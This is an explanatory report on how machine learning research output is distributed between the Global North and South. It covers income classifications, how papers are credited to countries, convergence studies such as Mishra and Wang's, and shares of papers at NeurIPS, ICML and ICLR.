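# Machine Learning Research in the Global North and Global South: The Output Gap and Its Link to Economic Development

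## What is compared, and how research output is counted

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computer programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Universities, government institutes and companies publish their research on it in papers, and each paper normally lists the institutions where its authors work. Anyone with a large enough database of papers can therefore add up how much research each country produces. Institutions in rich countries and in China publish most of the papers, while institutions in the poorest countries publish very few.

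Research output broadly follows national income, with large exceptions. China and India both publish more than their income per person would suggest, partly because they have such large populations. Scholars disagree about why output follows income and whether the pattern is fading. Part of the disagreement comes from how they choose which countries to compare and how they divide credit for papers written by people in several countries. Those two choices can make the gap look wide or narrow, even when the papers counted are the same.

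### North, South and income

The American political activist Carl Oglesby probably coined the term Global South, in the magazine *Commonweal* in 1969, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). He used it for countries that suffered under the "dominance" of the North. The idea of a world divided in two reached a wide public in 1980, when a committee led by the former German chancellor Willy Brandt published a report on international inequality. A line on the report's map, soon known as the Brandt Line, separated the wealthy industrialised countries from the rest. It does not follow the equator, since it puts Australia and New Zealand in the North and India and China in the South.

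Today "Global North" and "Global South" refer to a loose political division between richer, mostly industrialised countries and poorer, mostly formerly colonised ones. There is no official list of members, so anyone comparing the two groups has to make one. *The Brandt Line after forty years*, by the political scientist Nicholas Lees, places a state in the South if in 1980 it belonged to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, and in the North if it then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, classifies countries by region. Its developing economies are broadly Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand, though it specifies that a state belongs to either category by its own sovereign decision. The two lists differ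 on countries that matter for AI. South Korea was still in the Group of 77 in 1980, so Lees counts it as Southern, while UNCTAD counts it as developed. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Group of 77 nor the OECD, so Lees's comparison excludes it.

Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, would drop the term because it hides how diverse these countries are. Haug, Braveboy-Wagner and Maihold (2021), in *The ‘Global South’ in the study of world politics*, are more accepting and treat it as a "meta category", a tool for sorting global space to which different users attach different meanings. Lees makes the best empirical case for keeping it. He ranked states by real income in 1980 and 2015 and found that they had changed places somewhat within each group, but very few Southern states had overtaken any Northern one. In 2016, income at the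 South's 75th percentile had only reached the level of the North's 25th percentile in 1972.

For statistical work, most researchers prefer the World Bank's income groups, which follow a published rule. Every July, the Bank sorts economies into four classes by gross national income per person in the previous year. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the current thresholds, which apply until the end of June 2027.

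| Income group | National income per person, 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Mozambique, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Nigeria, Kenya |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Brazil |
| High | more than $14,375 | United States, Germany, Chile |

The examples come from the World Bank's country list for the year to June 2026 and remain correct after the July 2026 update. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six economies moved up in that update (Jordan, Micronesia, the Philippines, Sri Lanka, Viet Nam and Togo) and none moved down.

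The income thresholds are precise but somewhat arbitrary. They descend from lending rules of the 1980s, and Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* notes that incomes show no natural break at any of them. The Bank converts incomes to dollars at market exchange rates, averaged over three years, without adjusting for local prices. Some countries change class because their statistics are revised. Jordan moved up after its statistics office found the economy was nearly 10 per cent larger than it had thought, and Togo moved mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7 per cent. Viet Nam moved up because of real growth. Its reclassification still affects counts of papers by income group, because it shifts all of the country's research from the lower-middle total to the upper-middle one, even if the research itself hasn't changed.

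A country's income group often doesn't match its political grouping. Singapore, Chile and Saudi Arabia are high-income economies but count as developing on UNCTAD's regional list. Ukraine is in Europe but is an upper-middle-income economy. Findings about "the Global South" and "low- and middle-income countries" may therefore cover quite different sets of countries, even when researchers use the phrases as synonyms.

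### Where to put China

China's classification matters more than any other country's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on the field, ranks China first in both the number of AI publications and the citations they receive. China's income per person in 2025 was $14,230, only $145 below the high-income line.

Reclassifying China as high-income would change the measured gap between income groups even if every country's output stayed the same. Suppose the world publishes 100 papers: 50 in high-income countries, 35 in China, 10 in other upper-middle-income countries and 5 in poorer countries. While China is classed as upper-middle-income, that group has 45 papers to the high-income group's 50 and seems to have nearly caught up. If China moves to the high-income group, that group has 85 papers and the upper-middle-income group has 10.

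*Convergence and Inequality in Research Globalization* (Mishra and Wang, 2021), the largest study of the question, analysed some 56 million scientific articles from 218 countries and regions over 1980 to 2019. It concluded that upper-middle-income countries were catching up with high-income ones while the two lower income groups fell behind. China is in the upper-middle-income group and is the paper's leading example of a country catching up in AI. Any such result should also be shown with China excluded, so that readers can see whether the rest of the group follows the same trend.

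A further problem is that Mishra and Wang applied the Bank's 2020 classes to all four decades. This puts the economies that grew in the upper groups and leaves those that stagnated in the lower ones. If research grows along with income, part of the divergence they found at the bottom results from the sorting itself. Classes fixed at the start of the period would give a fairer test, but they would also put China in a much poorer group and make that group look like the one catching up.

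Lees's results also depend on how countries are counted. When he counts each state once, the North–South divide has barely changed, since China is one state among many. When he adds up the size of economies, the divide has narrowed considerably. The OECD's combined output fell from about four and a half times the South's in 1980 to about two and a half times four decades later, and China's share of the world economy rose tenfold. Most studies of research output also add up totals, so China affects their results more than it would if each country counted equally. Counts per head would change the picture again, as Stanford HAI finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers relative to population.

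China's government has an interest in China being classed as a developing country, because developing countries carry lighter international obligations. *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026), an editorial from the state-run Global Times republished by People's Daily, states that "China has always been a member of the Global South." It accuses those who would call China developed of wanting to separate it from the South, and notes that most people still regard Chile, Uruguay, Panama and Costa Rica as developing or emerging economies even though all four have crossed the high-income threshold. The editorial is clearly self-interested, but it is right that crossing this threshold does not by itself make a country developed. China could enter the high-income group as early as July 2027 and still belong to the Global South by its own declaration and UNCTAD's rule.

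### From a paper to a country

In machine learning, the finished product is usually a conference paper, whereas in most sciences it is a journal article and a conference talk is preliminary. Researchers submit full papers to annual conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and anonymous reviewers select which ones appear in the proceedings. Journals carry some of the theory and a great deal of applied work in fields such as medicine and engineering. Many authors also post preprints, which reviewers have not yet approved, on public servers such as arXiv. The same work can therefore appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a longer journal article, and database builders have to recognise the three as one. Counting only journals misses much of the field's most prominent research, and counting only leading conferences misses most of the applied work. Many published counts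 also cover all of AI, most of which is now machine learning.

A database looks up the location of the institution each author lists on the title page and credits the paper to that country. Mishra and Wang used the Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that Microsoft has since closed and whose data passed to a free successor, OpenAlex. In the versions they used, an author could have several institutions, each with a location and a country code.

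When the authors work in different countries, the counter must choose a rule. *Whole counting* gives every country on the paper one full credit. *Fractional counting* divides a single credit among the countries in proportion to their authors. Take a paper with three authors in the United States and one in Kenya, and then a hundred papers like it:

| | Whole counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
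| One paper: United States | 1 | 0.75 |
| One paper: Kenya | 1 | 0.25 |
| A hundred papers: United States | 100 | 75 |
| A hundred papers: Kenya | 100 | 25 |
| Sum of credits for a hundred papers | 200 | 100 |

Whole counting measures how many papers a country contributed to, while fractional counting estimates how much of the work it did. If Kenyan researchers make up a quarter of the authors on each of 100 joint papers a year, Kenya's output is 100 by whole counting and 25 by fractional counting. The choice also affects measured growth. If Kenyan researchers also write 20 papers a year by themselves, and the joint papers later double to 200 while the purely Kenyan ones remain at 20, Kenya's output rises from 120 to 220 by whole counting and from 45 to 70 by fractional counting. Wherever collaboration with richer countries is spreading, whole counts will rise faster than local research.

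Mishra and Wang use pure whole counting: one author in country A and ten in country B earn each country the same credit, so the national totals add up to more than the number of papers. Stanford HAI applies a similar rule to what it calls notable AI models, crediting a country if at least one author on the model's paper works there. Fractional counting is also imperfect because it assumes that every author contributed equally. A Kenyan researcher who conceived a four-author study and did most of the work still earns Kenya a quarter of a credit.

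### What the databases miss

Some papers don't count toward any country's total because their records lack author affiliations. Many of the sources for the Microsoft database did not report affiliations, especially for older publications, and Microsoft filled gaps by using software to extract them from PDF files, which introduced some errors. Missing affiliations can distort trends as well as levels. If a country's records improve over time, its output will seem to grow even if its researchers publish at a constant rate.

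The database also favoured internationally oriented work, typically in English, and Mishra and Wang warn that it can under-count countries where researchers publish in a local language, such as Japan, Russia, Brazil and China. Japan is a rich country, so the bias does not strictly follow national income. The bias probably distorts counts less in machine learning than in history or law, because the leading machine learning conferences work in English, but applied work written for a national readership is easily missed.

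Papers from company laboratories can also be credited to the wrong country. The database assigned multinational firms to the country of their headquarters, so papers from Microsoft's research laboratories in Asia, India and Cambridge all counted towards the United States. This undercounted research done in China and India. It also recorded international collaborations where there were none. When a Microsoft researcher in Beijing wrote a paper with a colleague at a university in the same city, the database counted it as a partnership between the United States and China. Stanford HAI's tallies by organisation list DeepMind, which is based in London, under Google. National totals derived from such company labels would undercount Britain in the same way.

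Research output is credited to the country where a researcher works, so a machine learning researcher who grew up and studied in Lagos and now works in Toronto adds to Canada's total and nothing to Nigeria's. This is appropriate for measuring what Nigerian institutions can do, but it badly understates how much Nigerians contribute to the field, and the error grows with emigration. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Those who moved earlier still count towards the country where they now work.

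### Convergence and the Matthew effect

Two old ideas lead to opposite expectations about whether the gap will narrow. *Convergence*, or catch-up, is a narrowing of the gap because poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. Latecomers can borrow methods that others have already developed, which is unusually easy in machine learning because so much code and data is free to download. The *Matthew effect* is the tendency of those who already have recognition to receive more of it. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in 1968 after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who have. Researchers cite names they know and seek out famous collaborators, and reputation then attracts money and students, which bring more reputation. Mishra and Wang add a reason specific to AI, the widening difference in computing power between large firms and non-elite universities. Explanations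 from colonial history also predict that an early lead will last, but because of institutions more than fame.

The evidence from national income gives catch-up only weak support. Lees calls proof of it as a general pattern "elusive", and finds that growth since 1980 was on average slower in the South than in the North. Research need not follow the same course, however, and whether the gap in output is narrowing can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If a country goes from 10 papers a year to 40 while a richer one goes from 1,000 to 2,000, the ratio between them falls from 100 to 50, but the difference grows from 990 papers to 1,960. If both countries kept growing at these rates, the poorer one would draw level between six and seven such periods after the start.

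Mishra and Wang acknowledge that no measure of convergence is widely accepted and that its causes are hard to prove. They therefore ask only whether the historically dominant countries are losing their share of the world's papers and citations, and they find both convergence and the Matthew effect, in different income groups. Shares are a sensible measure, but a falling share at the top does not show which countries gained. If high-income countries' share of all papers fell from 80 to 60 per cent and China gained the whole difference, the combined share of the other poorer countries would not change.

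## Counts of papers by country and income group

In 2024, researchers published about 258,000 AI papers, up from about 102,000 in 2013, according to Stanford HAI. This count covers English-language computer science publications listed in OpenAlex, so it leaves out much applied work in fields such as medicine. Stanford HAI uses whole counting and reports each world region's share of the credits. The last column of the table leaves out credits with no known country.

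| Region | Share of all credits, 2024 (%) | Share of credits with a known country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 26.42 | 42.2 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 13.52 | 21.6 |
| South Asia | 8.25 | 13.2 |
| North America | 8.18 | 13.1 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.27 | 6.8 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1.21 | 1.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83 | 1.3 |
| Unknown | 37.33 | – |

Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 15 per cent of the world's people, so even the higher figure of 1.3 per cent of papers is less than a tenth of its share of the population. North America has roughly 5 per cent of the people and 13 per cent of the papers, which is about thirty times as many papers per person as Sub-Saharan Africa. Latin America and the Caribbean, with about 8 per cent of the people, also has a very small share of papers for a region whose largest economies are upper-middle-income. Counting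 only English-language work probably lowers its share more than most regions'.

These regions do not match the North–South division. East Asia and the Pacific includes Japan, South Korea and Australia as well as China and Cambodia. Single countries also dominate several regional totals. India accounts for more than nine-tenths of South Asia's papers, and Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka and their neighbours account for the rest. China had 17.8 per cent of all credits, India 7.6 per cent and the United States 7.3 per cent, while Europe as a whole had 11.1 per cent. India now publishes slightly more than the United States, but the United States still has more of the 100 most-cited papers than any other country.

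### Papers with no known country

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that papers of unknown origin have the same geographic distribution as the rest, which is doubtful. When a paper gives no affiliation, OpenAlex can sometimes infer one from the author's most recent publications. This works badly for people who have published little, and Stanford HAI lists a limited publication record among the causes of missing countries. Papers from young research communities, which probably have more first-time authors, may therefore be more likely to have no country recorded.

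The reference lists in OpenAlex have a similar bias. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that they were missing more often for authors in poorer countries and at less prestigious institutions. Among Global South articles below the median in both institutional prestige and journal impact, 57 per cent had no references on record. Many of the same publishers supply both references and affiliations, and a small journal that sends in incomplete records may well omit both.

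The bias would have to be very large to change Africa's share substantially. If African papers were three times as common among papers whose country is unknown as among the rest, Sub-Saharan Africa's share would be about 2.3 per cent. For that share to reach 15 per cent, the region would need to have produced nearly 40 per cent of the papers whose country is unknown.

Missing country data are a more serious problem for year-to-year trends. The share of papers with no known country jumped in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the metadata, and such a jump lowers every known country's share. The American share fell by 3 percentage points that year, and some of that fall is probably an artefact. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn found records that listed authors without their affiliations. This worried Jahn because earlier studies had found OpenAlex's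 country coverage comparable to that of commercial databases.

### Other counts of the same field

Countries' shares vary somewhat with the counting rules. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) applies fractional counting to OpenAlex data prepared by the OECD. In this count, mainland China had 35.9 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2025, the European Union 12.4 per cent, the United States 12.0 per cent and India 9.8 per cent. Stanford HAI's shares for 2024, excluding papers whose country is unknown, are 29.2 per cent for China, 12.4 per cent for India and 12.0 per cent for the United States. China is far ahead in both counts and the American share is almost identical, but India is slightly above the United States in Stanford HAI's count and below it in Hung's. Hung's figures for 2025 are provisional, and only about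 51 per cent of the AI papers in the data have affiliations.

Draux, in *Research on artificial intelligence*, used a different database, Dimensions, and a broader definition of AI that includes bioinformatics, numerical mathematics, theoretical chemistry and computational psychology. Draux ranks the United States first, with 772,000 papers and 30 per cent of the total over roughly a decade to 2023, and China second, with 18 per cent. The American figure is doubtful because it conflicts with Draux's annual trend. Even spread over twelve years, it averages more than 64,000 papers a year. In the annual trend, however, the United States is behind the European Union at the start of the period, when the EU published a little over 30,000 papers, and behind China in 2023, when China published nearly 60,000.

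Draux's estimate for the poorer regions is closer to Stanford HAI's. Africa, South America and most Asian countries together contributed less than 5 per cent. The broader definition of AI evidently does not add a large body of research from these regions.

### Income groups since 2000

According to the latest count by income group, in the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), low- and middle-income countries produced 46 per cent of the world's AI papers between 2000 and 2024, and high-income countries produced 54 per cent. High-income countries have only 17 per cent of the world's population, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025).

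Low- and middle-income countries produced 46 per cent of the world's papers, close to the high-income share, but most of those papers came from China and India. China wrote 70 per cent of the upper-middle-income group's papers, and India wrote 68 per cent of the lower-middle-income group's. The other low- and middle-income countries, well over a hundred of them with nearly half the world's population, produced about 14 per cent of the world's papers, roughly as many as the United States alone.

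A 25-year total cannot show whether the poorer countries' share rose or fell over that period. The study by Mishra and Wang is still the best source on this trend because it follows the same income groups from the 1980s to the 2010s.

### How Mishra and Wang measured impact

Mishra and Wang covered twelve broad fields of science and engineering. They sorted 218 countries and regions into 83 high-income, 56 upper-middle-income, 50 lower-middle-income and 29 low-income ones. They measured output by the number of papers, and impact by citation counts and a measure called saliency.

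They wanted an alternative to citation counts, which have known defects. A paper typically takes seven to ten years to collect the citations it is due, so recent work looks weak. Citation habits differ between fields. Groups of authors can also inflate their counts by citing each other.

Saliency starts from the idea that Google used to rank web pages: a citation from an important paper should count for more than one from an obscure paper. The definition is circular, because each paper's importance depends on the importance of the papers that cite it. It can still be solved. In the basic form of the method, every paper *i* has a score *s(i)* that satisfies

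*s(i) = (1/λ) × Σ a(i, j) × s(j)*

The sum runs over all papers *j*, and *a(i, j)* is the strength of the citation from paper *j* to paper *i*, or zero if there is none. The constant *λ* is the same for every paper. A computer can give all papers equal scores at first, apply the formula, rescale the results and repeat until the scores settle. Three citations from high-scoring papers may then count for more than ten from low-scoring ones. Microsoft's version also gives a citation more weight if the citing paper refers to the cited one several times.

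To deal with the bias against new papers, Microsoft's program next estimates what each paper's score will be in five years, instead of scoring it on the citations it already has. The program was trained on more than two centuries of citation records. It predicted how scores would change from the records available at a past date, and was then adjusted to better match the actual changes.

Finally, Mishra and Wang add up the scores of all the papers from a country or income group and divide by the total for the world. If the world's AI papers in some year score 200 in total and one country's papers score 30, that country's share of saliency is 15 per cent.

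This measure is hard to manipulate, but it is not neutral between rich and poor countries. Citations from already influential papers count for more, which builds in some of the Matthew effect. Predictions based on past patterns could also underrate research from places that have only recently begun to produce good work. Mishra and Wang reject a common alternative, which compares a paper's citations with the norm for its field, partly because it ranked the United States behind Georgia, Hong Kong, Switzerland and Singapore in AI, which they say defies the AI community's shared understanding. That is a weak reason to reject a measure, since measurement is meant to test existing beliefs.

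### Who gained as the rich countries' share fell

Mishra and Wang report that high-income countries' share of AI output fell from 93.6 per cent in the 1980s to 68.8 per cent in the 2010s. Their share of saliency fell less, from 97.0 to 80.9 per cent. Mishra and Wang also give figures for the United States and China, from which the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| Share of world AI research (%) | Output, 1980s | Output, 2010s | Saliency, 1980s | Saliency, 2010s |
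|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.9 | 20.0 | 70.8 | 33.2 |
| Other high-income countries | 36.7 | 48.8 | 26.2 | 47.7 |
| China | 1.0 | 20.6 | 0.7 | 12.6 |
| All other countries | 5.4 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 |

The paper does not state explicitly whether the American figures are shares of the world total or of the high-income group's total, but only shares of the world total would fit its statement that China matched American output in the 2010s.

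China accounts for most of the convergence between income groups. High-income countries' share of output fell by 24.8 percentage points, while China's rose by 19.6. The combined share of all other middle- and low-income countries rose by 5.2 points, almost doubling from a very low base.

The American share of saliency, a measure of impact, fell by 37.6 percentage points. Other high-income countries, such as those in Europe, gained 21.5 of those points, China gained 11.9, and all other countries gained 4.2. More than half of the lost share therefore went to other rich countries rather than to the Global South.

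The poorer countries also have less impact for each paper they publish. In the 2010s China had 20.6 per cent of output and 12.6 per cent of saliency, and the remaining middle- and low-income countries had 10.6 and 6.5 per cent. The ratio of saliency to output is about 0.6 in both cases, compared with nearly 1.7 for the United States. Either the papers were weaker, or the research community gave them less attention than they deserved. Saliency does not show which.

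High-income countries' share of AI research is in the middle of the range for the sciences. In medicine, they still had 77.3 per cent of output and 87.9 per cent of impact in the 2010s. In materials science, their shares had fallen to 58.9 and 67.9 per cent. In the 1980s, they had between 91.9 and 95.8 per cent of output in all three fields, so poorer countries have caught up at quite different speeds in each.

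Countries below the upper-middle-income group did little catching up. Across all the sciences in the study, upper-middle-income and lower-middle-income countries produced about the same amount in the 1980s, but by the 2010s the upper-middle-income group produced almost five times as much. China produced more than half of that group's papers in the last two decades, and since the 2000s it has published more than all the lower-middle-income countries combined.

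This divergence is smaller without China, but it remains. If the upper-middle-income group produced five times as many papers as the lower-middle-income group, and China wrote just over half of them, the other upper-middle-income countries still produced a little under two and a half times as many. Some of this difference probably comes from using 2020 income classes for all four decades. Mishra and Wang suspect that the lower-income groups fell behind because they lacked China's research ties with rich countries.

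### Shares since 2000

Mishra and Wang's data end in 2019, before China's most recent surge, while Hung's yearly shares continue to 2025. The last row of the table below is the remainder after subtracting the countries Hung studied.

| Share of world AI papers (%) | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (mainland) | 4.9 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 35.9 |
| India | 1.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
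| United States | 27.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| European Union (27) | 29.5 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 12.4 |
| UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore | 23.1 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.4 |
| All other countries | 13.8 | 15.7 | 22.1 | 22.3 | 18.5 |

India's share rose almost ninefold in 25 years, with most of the increase before 2015. China's share was much less steady, falling by more than a third between 2010 and 2015. A drop that steep may partly reflect changes in the database's indexing as well as in Chinese researchers' output.

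The remainder contains nearly all of the Global South outside China and India, along with some rich countries such as Australia, Switzerland and Israel. Its share grew until about 2020 and has since shrunk by nearly 4 percentage points. Because the world total was growing, these countries did not necessarily publish fewer papers, but as a group they no longer kept pace. If the poorer countries in the remainder have gained share since 2020, the richer ones must have lost share, but the totals cannot show whether this happened.

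Hung applied two standard tests of convergence to the leading producers. One was for *sigma-convergence*, a shrinking spread between countries. Hung measured the spread as the standard deviation of the logarithms of their shares, so a doubling counts equally for a small producer and a large one. The spread was 0.99 in 2000, fell to about 0.94 in 2015 and rose to 1.16 in 2025.

*Beta-convergence* means that producers with small shares grow faster than those with large ones. The test fits a line to the data:

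*change in ln(share) = α + β × ln(share in the previous year)*

A clearly negative β would mean that smaller producers were catching up. Hung's estimate was 0.0007 with a standard error of 0.0064, which is indistinguishable from zero. The choice of countries should, if anything, have biased the estimate towards convergence, since China and India had small shares in 2000 and are in the sample partly because they later grew.

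These tests do not cover the poorest countries. The sample consists of eleven countries and the European Union, and only China and India are outside the high-income group. It also counts France, Germany and Spain twice, individually and as part of the EU. When Hung removed the duplicates, the spread still increased after 2015 but was lower in 2025 than in 2000. The safe conclusion is that inequality among the large producers has grown since the mid-2010s, and that China's rise caused most of the increase.

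### Faster growth and a wider gap

Across all the sciences, research output has grown faster in low-income countries than in high-income ones. Mishra and Wang report that output in high-income countries grew by 112.6 per cent from the 1980s to the 1990s, 92.5 per cent from the 1990s to the 2000s, and 81.2 per cent from the 2000s to the 2010s. The corresponding rates for low-income countries were 170.1, 187.7 and 281.8 per cent. Over the whole period, high-income output multiplied by about 7.4 and low-income output by almost 30.

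Suppose the high-income group began with 1,000 papers for every one from the low-income group. These starting figures are invented, but the growth rates are real.

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income papers | 1,000 | 2,126 | 4,093 | 7,416 |
| Low-income papers | 1 | 2.7 | 7.8 | 29.7 |
| Difference | 999 | 2,123 | 4,085 | 7,386 |
| Ratio | 1,000 | 787 | 527 | 250 |

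The ratio of the richer group's paper count to the poorer group's falls by three-quarters, while the difference between the two counts grows more than sevenfold. At these growth rates, the difference widens whenever the richer group starts with more than about four and a half times as many papers as the poorer one.

Mishra and Wang nevertheless say that low-income countries are diverging, because middle-income countries grew faster still. Both descriptions are correct, since low-income countries gained on high-income countries in relative terms but lost ground to middle-income ones. They also fell further behind high-income countries in the number of papers. That number probably matters most to a student or a ministry in a low-income country, because it better indicates how many people nearby know the subject. If both groups in the example kept growing at the rates of the last decade, the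 poorer one would need more than seventy years to catch up.

### Papers per person

Total paper counts tend to be higher for populous countries, which is one reason India's looks so strong. Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, compared AI papers per million people in sixteen lower-middle-income countries with those in Sweden, the United Kingdom, France and Hungary. The comparison used OECD data on papers written jointly by institutions, either within one country or across borders.

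In 2021 to 2023, the four richer countries published on average 17 times as many papers per million people as the sixteen poorer ones. Tunisia had the highest rate of the sixteen, at about a fifth of Sweden's. Sweden's rate was more than 500 times Myanmar's. Rates also varied widely among the poorer countries. Tunisia had 144 papers with foreign co-authors per million people, while Myanmar, Ivory Coast and Laos each had between 1.8 and 3.7.

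The World Bank's totals for 2000 to 2024 imply a smaller gap. High-income countries, with 54 per cent of the papers and 17 per cent of the people, published nearly six times as much per person as the rest of the world. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from China and India. Without them, the gap is about elevenfold, much nearer to Andersson Lipcsey's estimate.

Andersson Lipcsey left India out of the sample because it is a major source of AI technology. Low-income countries are missing for lack of data, and including them would almost certainly widen the average gap. The four richer countries are also too few to represent the whole Global North, although one of them, Hungary, is not among the strongest research systems.

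Between 2018–2020 and 2021–2023, the rate rose by an average of 60.1 per cent in the sixteen poorer countries and 25.4 per cent in the four richer ones. Bangladesh's rate grew fastest, by 128.5 per cent, and only Myanmar's fell. Andersson Lipcsey tentatively concludes that the gap may be narrowing.

The gap narrowed only as a ratio. If these averages are a fair guide, the richer countries published at about 22 times the poorer countries' rate in the earlier period and 17 times in the later one, but the difference in papers per million people grew by roughly a quarter. The data cover only two three-year periods, and the later one includes the pandemic. Part of the growth in the poorer countries' output may come from joint papers led from abroad. Only 3 per cent of Cambodia's collaborations were domestic, but Sweden's share was just 17.1 per cent, so a low share is not in itself a sign of weakness.

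### AI as a share of each country's research

Countries rank differently when their AI papers are compared with their other research. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) looked for papers in any field that used AI as a research method, such as a medical study that used a neural network to classify scans. They excluded papers that only discuss AI. They therefore measured the spread of AI through science, which overlaps with machine learning research but is much broader.

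They used a language model to read the abstracts of nearly 228 million works. The model first extracted the sentences describing methods, then listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not. To check the labels, the team had people code 911 abstracts. The coders agreed with the model on about 83 per cent of the works it labelled as using AI, and the model found about 96 per cent of the works that the coders had identified as using AI. However, abstracts often leave out methods. In a sample of articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, the share identified as using AI was 7.6 per cent based on the full text, but 2.1 per cent based on the abstracts alone.

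Castro-Torres and colleagues compared countries by AI-based papers per 100,000 people, crediting each paper to the country of its first author's institution. They included countries with at least a million people and 100 publications between 2002 and 2024. North America, northern and western Europe and Australia had the highest rates, and rates were also high in Poland, China, Saudi Arabia and Iran. The team calls sub-Saharan Africa's low rates the main evidence of persistent inequality.

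They then calculated the share of each country's papers that were AI-based. The countries with the highest shares lay in a belt from Indonesia to Algeria. India and its neighbours ranked near the top, although their rates per person were not especially high.

An invented example shows how both rankings can be right. One country has 10 million people and publishes 100,000 papers, of which 3,000 use AI. Another has 50 million people and publishes 5,000 papers, of which 400 use AI. The first country has 30 AI-based papers per 100,000 people and the second has 0.8, but AI appears in 3 per cent of the first country's papers and 8 per cent of the second's.

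Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that some Southern countries are concentrating their resources on AI, while research in the North remains more varied. This is plausible, but a high AI share could also come from a country's mix of subjects. Use of AI was by far the highest in computer science, at 23.5 per cent in 2024, so a country whose universities teach mostly computing and engineering will have a high share without any special effort. Cost may matter too, since a researcher can do some AI work with a laptop and free software but cannot do much experimental physics that way.

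A high share does not necessarily indicate strong research either. In every social science and humanities field, and in nearly all the health sciences, journals retracted AI-based papers more often than other papers. In education, they retracted 12.3 of every 1,000 AI-based papers. The team did not break down retraction rates by country, so the rates are not evidence that papers from the Indonesia-to-Algeria belt are less reliable.

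## Citations and acceptance at leading conferences

Machine learning researchers usually judge a paper's recognition by its citation count and by whether a leading conference accepted it. By both measures, high-income countries lead most of the Global South by more than they do in number of papers. China is the main exception, since its share of papers at leading conferences is now close to its share of all AI papers.

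### The 100 most-cited papers

Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year from 2021 to 2024. Its staff took the 150 most-cited papers of each year from OpenAlex and cut them to 100 after review. They used whole counting.

| Credits in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| Eight other places combined | 47 | 36 | 35 | 68 |

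In 2024, the eight other places were Hong Kong (15), Australia (14), the United Kingdom (9), Germany (8), Switzerland (7), Singapore (6), Canada (5) and India (4). All but India are high-income economies. Between 2021 and 2024, the United States lost 18 credits, China gained 8 and the other eight places together gained 21. India gained at most 3 of those 21. The 2024 list may still change, because its papers have had little time to collect citations.

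No African or Latin American country appears among these ten places. The fifteen organisations that Stanford HAI charts are all in the United States, mainland China, Hong Kong or Singapore. Both charts show only a selection, so they do not rule out African or Latin American co-authors on a few of the papers. The method could also hide such co-authors, because Stanford HAI counts an organisation's papers towards the country of its headquarters, according to its appendix.

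India and the United States each had a little over 7 per cent of all publication credits in 2024, but an American paper was about twelve times as likely as an Indian one to reach the top 100. It was 2.7 times as likely as a Chinese one. The difference between American and Chinese papers is much smaller across all papers. Although China received 20.6 per cent of AI citations in 2024 and the United States 12.6 per cent, American papers averaged about one and a half times as many citations as Chinese ones. The top 100 is a poor guide to typical work because it holds fewer than one in 2,500 of the year's papers, and a modest difference in averages can become very large at that extreme.

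### Papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2025) has the best recent counts by income group. It covers the papers accepted at the three leading machine learning conferences and splits one credit per paper equally among the institutions listed on it. The table gives each income group's share of the credits that went to institutions in a known country.

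| Share of papers (%) | High | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2015 | 96.1 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2020 | 90.0 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 69.5 | 29.4 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| ICML 2025 | 73.3 | 25.4 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| ICLR 2026 | 68.3 | 30.7 | 1.0 | less than 0.01 |

The upper-middle-income group, which includes China, increased its share of NeurIPS papers almost tenfold in a decade. The lower-middle-income group's share stayed at about 1 per cent, because the conference grew almost as fast as the group's credits, which rose from 3.6 papers to 41.4. At the three most recent conferences combined, low-income countries earned credit for the equivalent of fewer than four papers out of about 12,000.

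By Hung's fractional count, India alone produced 9.8 per cent of the world's AI papers in 2025. The whole lower-middle-income group, including India, has a share at NeurIPS of about a tenth of that figure. China produced 35.9 per cent of all AI papers in the same count, not far above its income group's 29.4 per cent share at NeurIPS.

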